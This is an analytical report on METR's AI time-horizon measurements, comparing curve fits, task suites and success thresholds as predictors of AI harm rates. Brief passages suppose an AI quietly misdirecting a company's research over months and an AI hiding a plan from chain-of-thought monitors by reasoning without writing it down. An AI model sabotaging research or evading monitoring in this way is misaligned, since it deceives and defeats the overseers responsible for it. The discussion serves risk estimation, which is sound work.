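A handful of tasks can affect a horizon estimate as much as the choice of curve. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench tasks. Removing the public tasks changes most AIs' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but reduces Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of its advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks comes from RE-Bench. On one of those tasks, Opus 4.5 failed every time and Opus 4.6 passed every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are legitimate. Barry considers task selection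 the largest source of uncertainty overall, and is least confident about the effect of errors in the human times.

These differences may be tolerable in a risk estimate. In the invented example with k = 0.5, cutting the new AI's horizon by 35% lowers its predicted rate by 19%, and cutting it by 40% lowers the rate by 23%. Random error in the event counts alone gave a range of 14 to 117 around a prediction of 40. For harms that rare, an analyst would gain more from collecting more risk data than from improving the success curve.

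The logistic curve is not derived from a theory of how AIs fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, and treats the curve as a convenient summary of the results. The paper also fits a curve in which success decays exponentially with the time humans take. The two curves rank the AIs in much the same order and give horizons of similar size.

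### Replacing the straight line with a curve

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AIs by the same amount, whether the task goes from 1 minute to 2 or from 4 hours to 8. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's public data on 26 AIs and the 228 tasks of TH1.1. They used the single-slope fit as their baseline after confirming that it beat METR's standard fit on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

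Their first statistical model is

log-odds(success) = ability − β × f(log2(human time))

where f is a spline, a smooth curve that can bend but, in this case, can never go down. In the baseline, f is a straight line. All the AIs share the same f, so it describes how difficulty depends on task length and not the quirks of any one AI. Barry had also tried splines, without improving on the straight line. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because each AI had its own.

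Their second model also gives each task its own difficulty. The spline sets the expected difficulty for a task of that length, and the task can be harder or easier, partly depending on its family. This is a form of item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students at the same time.

Nguyen and Fithian used four scores to compare the models on task families left out of the fit. Two scores rate the predicted chances of success. One of these is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted chance and the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail). The other two scores rate the 50% and 80% horizons directly, by penalising failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones. Both models beat the baseline on all four scores under each of three ways of weighting the tasks, making 12 comparisons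 in total.

The improvement is concentrated in the middle of the capability range, especially among six AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual AIs, the improvement is too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest AIs, the two new models and the baseline give nearly the same curve.

The straight line fits poorly between 2 and 30 minutes, where the spline is nearly flat. This may be partly because people spend much of a short task on things that are not hard for an AI. Kwa and colleagues reviewed recordings of human attempts and found that reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer took 25% to 75% of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes.

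Horizons within the flat stretch are hard to estimate precisely because a small gain in ability moves the 50% point a long way. For some of the six AIs, the new horizon falls outside METR's original 95% range.

### Repeated runs mostly agree

Nguyen and Fithian also checked how often all of an AI's runs on a task had the same result. If an AI's chance of success on a task depended only on how long the task takes humans, and runs were independent, all the runs would have the same result in about 60% of cases. In METR's data, they did in 83%. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and particular AIs are also good or bad at particular tasks. Running the same tasks again therefore adds little information about an AI's horizon, and METR would learn more by adding tasks.

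The agreement between runs also affects how much an attacker gains from trying again. Suppose an attacker has an AI attempt a harmful task six times, and the task takes humans as long as the AI's 50% horizon. If the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 98% of the time. But GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of tasks near its horizon and never succeeds on another third. If it succeeds half the time on the rest, the chance of at least one success in six attempts is only 66%. A risk model that treated the attempts as independent would overstate how much retrying helps.

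### What the flat stretch does to a risk regression

Suppose the rate of some harm doubles with each equal step in ability. Suppose also that an AI needs one such step to lengthen its horizon from 3 minutes to 30, three more to reach 5 hours, and another three to reach 50 hours. These numbers are invented, but the pattern follows the spline.

| Horizon | Steps in ability from the first AI | Harmful events per 10,000 runs |
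|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 0 | 1 |
| 30 minutes | 1 | 2 |
| 5 hours | 4 | 16 |
| 50 hours | 7 | 128 |

A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the rate for the first three AIs would predict about 51 events for the fourth, well under half the true figure. The rate climbs faster once the horizon passes 30 minutes, entirely because of the tasks METR used to define the scale. Harm is equally sensitive to ability throughout, though an analyst might conclude from the faster climb that it becomes more sensitive at that point.

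The opposite error is possible at the top of the range. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not keep rising steadily on tasks longer than those METR has now. If difficulty in the next suite stayed flat between, say, two-day and two-week tasks, a modest improvement could raise an AI's horizon from two days to two weeks, and the regression would predict an unjustified jump in risk.

None of this changes the order of the AIs, so a rank-based test of whether AIs with longer horizons tend to have higher risk rates gives the same result on any scale that preserves that order. The scale does matter for predicting how high the next rate will be.

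### Rasch ability as an alternative

The ability term in Nguyen and Fithian's equation is a Rasch ability. An increase of one unit multiplies the odds of success on every task by about 2.7. Equal steps in ability therefore have a consistent meaning within the suite, unlike equal steps in log horizon.

However, METR's published horizons track Rasch abilities almost exactly. Nguyen and Fithian found this match visibly closer than the match between METR's horizons and those from their own second model. Their explanation is that an AI's ability depends on its results across the whole suite, while the flat stretch covers only part of it. METR's straight line is accurate enough overall to recover the ability, but converting that ability into minutes introduces an error because the conversion ignores the flat stretch.

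The distortion in the invented example therefore mainly affects accurate horizons, and METR's published figures are largely free of it. If risk follows ability, replacing METR's figures with Nguyen and Fithian's more accurate estimates could make the risk regression worse. Their estimates are preferable for claims about which tasks an AI can do, such as whether it can complete half of all 20-minute tasks.

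The advantage of switching to a Rasch score would be practical, because evaluators can calculate it without human times and so could add tasks that nobody has timed. This matters most for long tasks, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take 8 hours or more. Errors in the human times would also no longer affect the covariate.

Kwa and colleagues did not use standard item response theory, partly because it estimates task difficulty from all the AIs' results, so one AI's score can depend on how the others did. METR's method fits each AI separately. With Rasch scores, adding a new AI could change the scores of the old ones, and the analyst would have to refit the risk regression each time. Rasch scores also don't solve the problem of AIs becoming too capable for the task suite, since an AI that passes every task has no finite score.

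*BRIDGE* (2026) estimates task difficulty from AI results and converts it to human time in hours. It uses METR's tasks to fit the relationship between difficulty and human time, then estimates human times for benchmarks that have none. But it assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and this assumption fails for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes.

Lewis argues more generally in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale, on which each step is the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Each step in Rasch ability multiplies the odds of passing a METR task by the same factor, but it need not be the same amount of improvement in anything else. A step could make one kind of harm possible and make no difference to another.

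A risk regression can work without a true interval scale, as long as the rate of harm has a stable relation to the scale used. METR's horizons are a reasonable default because they are published and nearly equivalent to Rasch abilities. Refitting the regression with Nguyen and Fithian's horizons is a useful check. If the prediction changes much, it probably depends heavily on AIs with horizons between 2 and 30 minutes, and the analyst should also refit the regression without those AIs.

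## Measurements on other sets of tasks

Changing the tasks can alter horizons more than changing the success curve does. METR has revised its suite twice, and researchers have measured AIs on other kinds of work. A uniform shift or an even stretch of the log scale leaves risk predictions unchanged, so only uneven changes matter for those predictions.

### From TH1 to TH1.1

METR's TH1.1, released in January 2026, has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or longer, up from 14 in TH1. The release notes give horizons for seven AIs on both suites. The last column of this table shows how far each TH1.1 horizon is from the value it would have if the TH1 scale were stretched evenly.

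| AI | TH1 horizon (minutes) | TH1.1 horizon (minutes) | Change | Departure from an even stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | -35% | +21% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | -57% | -30% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% | +8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | +6% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | +14% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | +24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | -27% |

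From TH1 to TH1.1, the measured horizons of both versions of GPT-4 fell and those of every later AI rose. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to GPT-4's therefore grew by a factor of 2.4 for the March version and about 3.6 for the November version. In the earlier example, where some harm was ten times as frequent with GPT-5 as with the November GPT-4, k falls from 0.83 on TH1 to 0.56 on TH1.1. This makes risk seem a third less sensitive to the horizon, although neither AI's risk has changed.

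Most of the change is an even stretch. One doubling of the horizon on TH1 corresponds to about 1.26 doublings on TH1.1, and this simple conversion accounts for 98% of the variation in the seven new log horizons. A regression on all seven AIs would have a k about a fifth smaller on TH1.1 but would make similar predictions. (The stretch also makes progress look faster. METR's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.)

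The departures in the last column, which reach about 30%, are the ones that could distort a prediction. With a k of 0.5, a horizon that is 30% too short lowers the predicted rate by just 16%. A line through only two AIs is much more sensitive to such departures. In the example with GPT-4 and GPT-5, the predicted rate for Opus 4.5 fell from 84% above GPT-5's to 25% above it. The lower k accounts for slightly more than half of that fall. The rest comes from Opus 4.5's horizon, which fell from 2.1 times GPT-5's to 1.5 times.

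METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it added them without a strict selection rule. It considers the new suite better overall and accepts a small change in what the horizon measures. A forecaster can tolerate that change, but a risk analyst who has already fitted a regression to the old horizons has to redo it with the new ones.

Starting again may not be possible for every AI, because METR remeasured only 14 of the 33 AIs that had TH1 horizons. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, some needed large changes to their scaffolds, and some had been too far behind the best AIs to affect the trend. Older AIs also have the longest incident records. The analyst could use the stretch to convert a horizon measured only on TH1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 122 minutes on TH1, would get about 148 minutes on TH1.1, with a typical error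 of around 25% either way. That is probably accurate enough for a risk estimate, although seven AIs are few to base a conversion on, and none of them has a TH1 horizon between 9 and 56 minutes.

### How much depends on a few tasks

For much of 2025, the best AIs had horizons between one and four hours. *How to game the METR plot* points out that TH1 had only 14 tasks in that range, so a developer could noticeably lengthen an AI's horizon by getting it to pass one or two more of them.

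When a range of task lengths contains only a few tasks, those tasks can strongly affect an AI's measured horizon. METR first gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 59 minutes, even though it passed about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours. It failed all six tasks of two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. Most of those six were capture-the-flag contests, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. According to the post, Anthropic may have avoided training the AI to hack. If so, its horizon partly reflects a safety decision and probably understates its ability on machine-learning research tasks of the same length.

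Claude Opus 4.5 had a similar gap. According to a reader's comment under the post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon*, it passed about a quarter of the two- to four-hour tasks and about half of the four- to sixteen-hour tasks. A logistic curve has to fall as tasks get longer, so it can't represent that pattern. METR said it had too few long tasks to put a firm upper limit on the AI's horizon.

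HCAST's task descriptions are public, so a developer could train on similar problems, whether or not it meant to raise its score. OpenAI has openly targeted some of these skills in its Codex coding models. Such training would lengthen an AI's horizon more than it improved the AI's other work, so a regression could predict too large a change in risk. Hacking is an exception, because an AI that has practised on hundreds of hacking contests may be more dangerous as a hacker, and the rise in its horizon would be informative about that risk.

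The post also argues that the horizon adds little to an accuracy score. Its author assumed the same steepness for every AI, calculated horizons from each AI's overall pass rate and found much the same upward trend. A commenter gave the overall scores as 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Opus 4.5. The five-point gain from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 corresponds to a doubling of the horizon, which would raise the predicted rate of harm by about 40% with a k of 0.5.

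A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that the exponential trend doesn't depend on the logistic curve, because other curves produce it too. The tasks' lengths are spread roughly evenly on a log scale, and AIs' scores on them rise at a roughly steady pace. For a risk regression on a fixed suite, the share of tasks passed contains nearly the same information as the horizon. The reason to convert that share into minutes is that minutes should keep the same meaning when the suite changes, but the move to TH1.1 suggests that they do so only approximately.

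The post also objects that human time may predict little about tasks longer than a minute. A commenter tested this by removing the single-step tasks, which take people seconds. The decline in success with each doubling of human time stayed almost the same, but the R² fell from 0.83 to 0.51. A member of the team that built the tasks explained that some fall was to be expected, because a narrower range of lengths leaves less variation for length to explain. Still, about half of the variation in average success among the longer tasks comes from something other than human time. METR gives topic and "messiness" as examples, and says that the result depends a lot on which types of task happen to be common at a given length.

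METR's staff largely accept the criticism of the suite's composition. One of the original paper's authors replied that the limited number and distribution of tasks should be near the top of any list of ways people over-interpret the horizon. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even TH1.1 as nearly saturated, a month after its release. In May, METR marked values above 16 hours as unreliable.

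### The longer tasks of TH2

METR released its next suite, TH2, in November 2026 with the capability update by Kinniment and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), TH2 adds tasks that should take people far longer than any in the original suite, and tasks that are more open-ended. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the best AIs, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

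Human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. Timing three people on one 40-hour task would take 120 hours of skilled labour, and more if some of them failed. Estimates make it practical to include long tasks, but the horizon then depends less on times people actually took. If the estimates are worst on the longest tasks, the error mainly affects the horizons of the newest AIs, whose risk the analyst most wants to predict.

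The gap between Opus 4.6's 12 hours on TH1.1 and GPT-6 Astra's working week on TH2 therefore reflects both progress and a change of scale. Putting both AIs in one regression requires several AIs measured on both suites, with horizons spread widely enough to show whether one scale is stretched relative to the other. Nguyen and Fithian also recommend reading horizons from any new suite alongside diagnostic plots. The most useful plot compares how hard tasks are for AIs with how long they take humans, and would show whether difficulty levels off anywhere among the week-long tasks.

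METR also included tasks that require judgment and have no automatic check. In one, AIs designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, but Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas AIs from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". In another task, AIs scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

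Because there are few of these tasks, they are better suited to comparing AIs with people than to measuring a trend. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. The direction of the gap is plausible, though, because developers train AIs heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America notes that checking is easy for code and mathematics but hard for tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to appear.

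Harmful tasks also differ in how easily an AI can check its progress. An AI that attacks a network gets quick feedback, such as whether a password works. An AI that tries to steer a company's research off course over several months gets very little, and has to judge which changes would matter and which ones people would notice. A long horizon on checkable tasks is therefore better evidence that an AI can attack a network than that it can misdirect research. An analyst who used it to predict both would probably overestimate the risk of the subtle, long-running harm, at least while AIs' judgment lags behind their performance on checkable tasks.

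### Horizons for other kinds of work

METR's July 2025 study of other domains used nine existing benchmarks, including mathematics contests, science questions, programming problems, computer use and self-driving. The best AIs of the time had horizons of roughly one to several hours on the science, mathematics and programming benchmarks. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, in which an AI works from images of the screen. METR summarises the results as similar exponential trends at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

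An analyst could predict accidents in computer use from software horizons if the ratio between horizons in the two domains were the same for every AI. However, with a k of 0.5, using a computer-use horizon for one AI and software horizons for the others in the same regression would change that AI's predicted rate by a factor of 6 to 10.

AIs' success at answering questions about videos, however, barely depended on how long the task took a person. That makes sense if the answer lies in a single scene, since an extra half hour of footage adds to a person's time without making the question much harder. METR's equation still produces a horizon from such data, but the number is very unstable. If an AI improves from a 50% to a 60% success rate on tasks of some length, the growth in its horizon depends on β, which measures how steeply success falls with human time. The horizon grows by a factor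 of 1.6 with a β of 0.6, the average on METR's original suite, but threefold with a β of 0.25 and about 17-fold with a β of 0.1. The same improvement could therefore look like a minor update or several years of progress.

Mertens and colleagues at MIT studied whether AIs improve at ordinary jobs in the way METR's results suggest. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* contrasts two patterns. In a "crashing wave", AIs go from almost never completing a group of tasks to almost always completing them within a few years. In a "rising tide", they improve gradually on a wide range of tasks at once. METR's figures imply a wave, because with a β of 0.6, going from 5% to 95% success on tasks of a given length takes about 10 doublings of the horizon, or a little over three years if the horizon doubles every four months. Across thousands of workplace tasks, the MIT team found fast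 improvement that looked more like a tide.

If success at ordinary work rises broadly and depends only weakly on task length, the time horizon is a poor predictor of harms that arise in that work, such as bad advice in a letter to a client. The share of tasks an AI completes would be a steadier predictor. It would also be more closely related to the rate of these harms, because many of them come from short tasks that the AI gets wrong.

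AIs also succeed less often on messier tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in METR's original paper, from early 2025, no AI succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks. AIs have improved enormously since then, but they still do worse on messier work. METR later found that AIs' measured performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result and not just whether it passes automatic tests. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its AIs do less well on tasks its own employees set than on METR's original suite.

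Some tasks suit AIs better than the ones METR uses to measure time horizons. MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, asks an AI to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the source code. AIs can complete some of these tasks that would take people weeks, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6, for example, rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of 16,000 lines, although its TH1.1 horizon was only about 12 hours. An AI with a 12-hour horizon can succeed at some week-long tasks because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. But MirrorCode tasks are also unusually favourable to AIs, because the AI can run the original program as often as it likes and compare the outputs to find what remains to be fixed.

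Even on a fixed set of questions, the horizon depends on how the AI is allowed to work. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measured the AI on 37 benchmarks where it had to answer without first writing out any reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT). The 50% horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour because the AI was close to the limit of what the suite could measure. The UK AI Security Institute got 30 minutes on mathematics alone. GPT-6 Astra's horizon on TH2 is a working week, which at 40 hours is 60 to 160 times the 15 to 40 minutes measured without CoT.

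Part of this gap arises because one set of tasks consists of short questions and the other of long projects. Still, the horizon without written reasoning could be a better covariate for some harms. Developers often monitor an AI by reading its reasoning. To hide a plan from such a monitor, an AI would have to work it out without writing it down, and its ability to do so may grow at a different pace from its ability to finish software projects.

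### One general horizon or one for each domain

A general horizon is enough for a risk regression if AIs keep the same relative positions across domains. METR's finding of similar trends in many domains suggests that these positions roughly hold over several years, a period in which all AIs improve a great deal. The finding is weaker evidence about AIs released within a few months of each other, because a developer can train hard for one domain and hold back in another.

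Hacking is the clearest example. Two AIs could both have 8-hour general horizons but have hacking horizons of 8 hours and 1 hour, because the second AI's developer removed hacking material from its training. If the rate of successful attacks is proportional to the hacking horizon raised to the power k, and k is 0.5, the first AI's rate would be about 2.8 times the second's. A regression on the general horizon would predict the same rate for both.

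Domain horizons are noisier than general ones because they are based on fewer tasks. METR's estimates, which use a few hundred tasks, already have error bars of about a factor of two in either direction. A suite with a quarter as many equally varied tasks would have error bars of roughly a factor of four. A hacking horizon based on twenty contests could therefore predict attacks less well than a general horizon, even though it measures the more relevant skill.

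An analyst with both kinds of horizon can let the data decide by fitting

log(rate) = a + b·log2(general) + c·(log2(domain) − log2(general))

The last term is the AI's relative strength in the domain where the harm would occur. If c is near zero, that strength adds nothing to the prediction and the general horizon is enough. If c is close to b, the general horizon cancels out and only the domain horizon matters. Values in between are likely when the domain horizon is noisy. Estimating c requires many AIs that are unusually strong or weak in the domain, since the estimate depends entirely on them.

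Until someone has measured that many AIs on common suites, the choice of horizon has to depend on how the harm happens. METR's general horizon is already close to a domain horizon for sabotage of software or AI research, because its tasks come from that work. A hacking horizon is preferable for attacks on computer networks, as long as the suite is large and every AI in the regression has taken it. Computer-use tasks are the natural basis for a horizon that predicts accidents while operating a desktop. No horizon is yet based on enough tasks for harms that depend on judgment, and the general one serves better there as a rough upper limit on skill than as a predictor of the rate.

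## The choice of success rate

METR publishes both a 50% and an 80% horizon for each AI. A risk analyst might prefer the 80% horizon, since an AI that fails half the time seems unlikely to do much harm. How much the choice affects a regression depends on how steeply each AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

### From 50% to 80%

An AI's 80% horizon follows from its 50% horizon and the steepness β of its success curve. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Since the log-odds fall by β with each doubling of human time, the AI reaches 80% on tasks that are 1.386/β doublings shorter than its 50% horizon:

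80% horizon = 50% horizon × 2^(−1.386/β)

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and the figures in Barry's research note for METR imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. The gap is 3.4 doublings, so β is about 0.41. With a β of 0.6, the average on TH1, the gap would be 2.3 doublings and the 80% horizon would be about 2 hours 25 minutes.

The 80% horizon is calculated from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, so it is not a separate measurement. The curve has only two parameters and can't fit an AI's results on short and long tasks independently. If an AI improved only on 20-hour tasks, its curve would become shallower and its 80% horizon could fall.

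Careless failures on easy tasks can lengthen the 50% horizon, but they shorten the 80% horizon. When Barry changed Opus 4.6's results on the shortest tasks to passes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. If carelessness also causes accidents, accident rates could therefore seem to rise with the 50% horizon and fall with the 80% horizon.

### What the threshold does to a regression

Taking logarithms of the formula gives

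log2(80% horizon) = log2(50% horizon) − 1.386/β

If every AI has the same β, switching to 80% subtracts the same number from every AI's log horizon. The intercept of the risk regression changes, but the slope and the predictions don't. If β differs between AIs, the switch lowers some AIs' log horizons more than others and can change their ranking.

METR's published figures imply different values of β. This table uses TH1 results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (quoted in Ord 2025, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*) and for o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5 (collected by tdo), and TH1.1 results for Opus 4.6.

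| AI | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 | 0.70 |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 | 0.63 |
| Grok 4 | 1 hour 50 minutes | under 20 minutes | over 5.5 | under 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes | 10.3 | 0.41 |

Grok 4 is ahead of o3 at 50% and behind it at 80%. Otherwise, the AIs keep their order, and the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon increases as the horizon grows. A steady increase does little to worsen a prediction, because it compresses the log scale evenly. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, the 50% horizon grows by 1.2 doublings and the 80% horizon by 0.7, so a k of 0.5 for the 50% horizon would become about 0.8 for the 80% horizon.

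An uneven change can distort the prediction much more. In the invented example, AIs with horizons of 2 and 8 hours had 10 and 20 harmful events in 10,000 runs, and the prediction for an AI with a 32-hour horizon was 40. If β is 0.6 for the first and last of these AIs but 0.4 for the one with the 8-hour horizon, their 80% horizons are 24 minutes, 43 minutes and 6 hours 27 minutes. The first two are so close together that k rises from 0.5 to about 1.2, and the prediction rises to about 270.

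The differences in β may not be real, since a single slope for all AIs predicts held-out tasks better. With a shared slope, Opus 4.6's horizons are about 8 hours 20 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 36 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.2, which is close to GPT-5's. The choice of threshold therefore doesn't matter to an analyst who uses the shared-slope fit. Among the published horizons, the 80% figures warrant more caution than the 50% figures, because reasonable alternative curves raise the 80% figures by up to 100% for recent AIs but lower the 50% figures by at most 35%.

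### The half-life model

The ratio between thresholds is also a clue to how AIs fail. Ord proposed that an AI has a constant failure rate within a task, measured per minute of human time and not per minute that the AI runs. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive isotope, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

chance of success = 2^(−task length / 50% horizon)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For example, an AI with a one-day time horizon at a 50% success rate has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, because it has to succeed on both days.

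Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of subtasks that must all succeed. This would also mean that AIs are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The model has a single parameter, so the 50% horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon should be about a third (0.32) as long as the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh as long, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth.

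Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough to his model's prediction given the noise. But METR found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth of 50% horizons across the AIs in its original paper, and for Opus 4.6 the fraction is a tenth.

A mix of feasible and impossible tasks could explain the wider gap. Suppose an AI can't do 10% of the tasks at any given length, perhaps because they need a skill it lacks, and has a constant failure rate on the rest. It must then complete 89% of the feasible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks, but only 56% of them to succeed on half. Under the half-life formula, its 50% horizon is five times its 80% horizon, as in METR's original results. If 16% of tasks are impossible, the ratio is about ten. In both cases the AI has no 99% horizon, because its success rate can't exceed 90% or 84%, respectively,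 even on the shortest tasks.

Ord acknowledged in a footnote that some tasks might be easier than others of the same length. On most tasks, GPT-5's repeated runs either all pass or all fail, which looks more like a mix of easier and harder tasks than like pure chance.

### Fits with a falling failure rate

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant rate after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, to METR's data. It can be written as

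chance of success = 2^(−(task length / 50% horizon)^s)

The half-life model is the special case in which s is 1. If s is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of s were below 1 for every AI and clustered around 0.6. At 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 6.6 times shorter than the 50% horizon. The estimates changed little as AIs improved. Newer AIs had lower failure rates throughout the task, but their rates fell during it in much the same pattern as those of older AIs.

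For people, s was about 0.37, so a person would be more likely to succeed at long tasks than an AI with the same 50% horizon. On tasks eight times as long as that horizon, the formula gives the person a 22% chance of success and the AI 9%, while a constant failure rate would give both 0.4%. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord noted in an earlier paper that this could mean people are better at correcting mistakes, or just that the testers varied in ability.

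A similar ambiguity applies to AIs, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can also produce a falling rate. An analyst shouldn't infer from s that an agent becomes safer the longer it runs.

The curves agree near 50% and disagree about very reliable performance. This table shows what each implies for an AI with a 12-hour horizon.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3 hours 52 minutes | 10 minutes |
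| Weibull, s = 0.6 | 1 hour 49 minutes | 37 seconds |
| METR's curve, β = 0.6 | 2 hours 25 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| METR's curve, β = 0.41 | 1 hour 10 minutes | 19 seconds |

The 80% horizons differ by a factor of about three, and the 99% horizons by more than 30. Better curve-fitting won't resolve the difference with the present data. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull overall, and Barry found that the two curves predicted held-out tasks about equally well. Yet Ord reports that the fitted Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of that from METR's curve.

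### Are the published 80% horizons too long?

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are too long by roughly a factor of ten. The argument depends on what "80% success" means when tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Moss defines the typical horizon as the task length at which an AI has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task of that length. The marginal horizon is the useful one for predicting what an AI will do in practice.

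Suppose an AI has a typical success rate of 80% on one-hour tasks, or odds of 4 to 1. Half of the tasks are easier than average, with odds 20 times better, and half are harder, with odds 20 times worse. The AI passes 99% of the easier tasks and 17% of the harder ones, for an average of 58%. The average is below 80% because the success rate can rise by at most 20 percentage points on the easier tasks but can fall by up to 80 on the harder ones. At a typical success rate of 50%, the gains and losses cancel out, so the two definitions agree.

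Moss fitted an item response model that gives each task its own difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical 80% horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal one was 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15 minutes. Moss first assumed that METR's figure was a typical horizon, in which case it would badly overstate what the AI can do on a random task.

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that its method is closer to the marginal version. METR fits its curve to all runs on tasks of each length, whether hard or easy, so variation in difficulty already makes the curve shallower and the 80% horizon shorter. Moss accepted that METR's figure was not the typical horizon but doubted that it was the marginal one.

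A statistician who works with METR agreed with Moss's definition but got the opposite result. The statistician's Bayesian model gave marginal 80% horizons for recent AIs that were about twice METR's figures. The results probably differ because Moss treated errors in the estimated human times as real variation in difficulty, which increases the spread and shortens the marginal horizon. The statistician calculated horizons only from tasks that people had completed.

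Nguyen and Fithian's second model also averages over tasks of varying difficulty, but its curves for the strongest AIs are almost the same as the shared-slope fit's. This similarity would be very surprising if a simple fit overstated 80% horizons tenfold. METR's figures for recent AIs are more likely to be too short than too long, perhaps by a factor of two.

Even if Moss were right, a tenfold error common to all AIs would not affect a risk regression, but it would matter for claims about a single AI, such as whether it can reliably carry out a 30-minute attack.

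### Why METR doesn't report 99%

METR gives several reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and makes human completion times harder to measure. The estimate would also be much more sensitive to the choice of method and to broken tasks.

Measuring a 99% time horizon would require more tasks than TH1.1 contains. An AI with a true success rate of 99% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 different tasks in a row. An AI would therefore have to pass about 300 tasks of one length without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that its success rate at that length is above 99%. TH1.1 has 228 tasks for all lengths combined. And if one task in 50 were broken, no AI could score above 98%, so none would appear to have a 99% horizon.

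METR expects 99% horizons to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two trends are so alike. Their doubling times in METR's original data were 212 and 213 days. If the 99% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, a regression would fit equally well with either. But METR's expectation is an extrapolation from two thresholds on the same two-parameter curve, and it is weak evidence about whether AIs with equal 50% horizons are equally reliable.

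### Matching the threshold to the harm

An analyst who knows roughly how long a harmful task takes a person doesn't need to choose a threshold. The AI's curve gives its chance of success at that length, and the log-odds of that chance can be the covariate. This gives the same predictions as the log horizon if all the AIs share the same β, and if they don't, it uses each curve at the task length that matters for the harm. A threshold is still useful when the length is unknown or the harm covers many kinds of task.

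Low thresholds suit harms that an attacker can easily attempt many times, such as looking for a flaw in a private copy of some software. If attempts were independent, an AI with a 3.4% chance per attempt would have an even chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. On METR's curve with a β of 0.6, the success rate falls to 3.4% for tasks 48 times as long as the 50% horizon. Real attempts at the same task are far from independent, though, so retrying helps much less than this. METR already runs each task several times, so an analyst could measure the benefit of retrying directly by fitting a curve to the share of tasks that an AI solves at least once.

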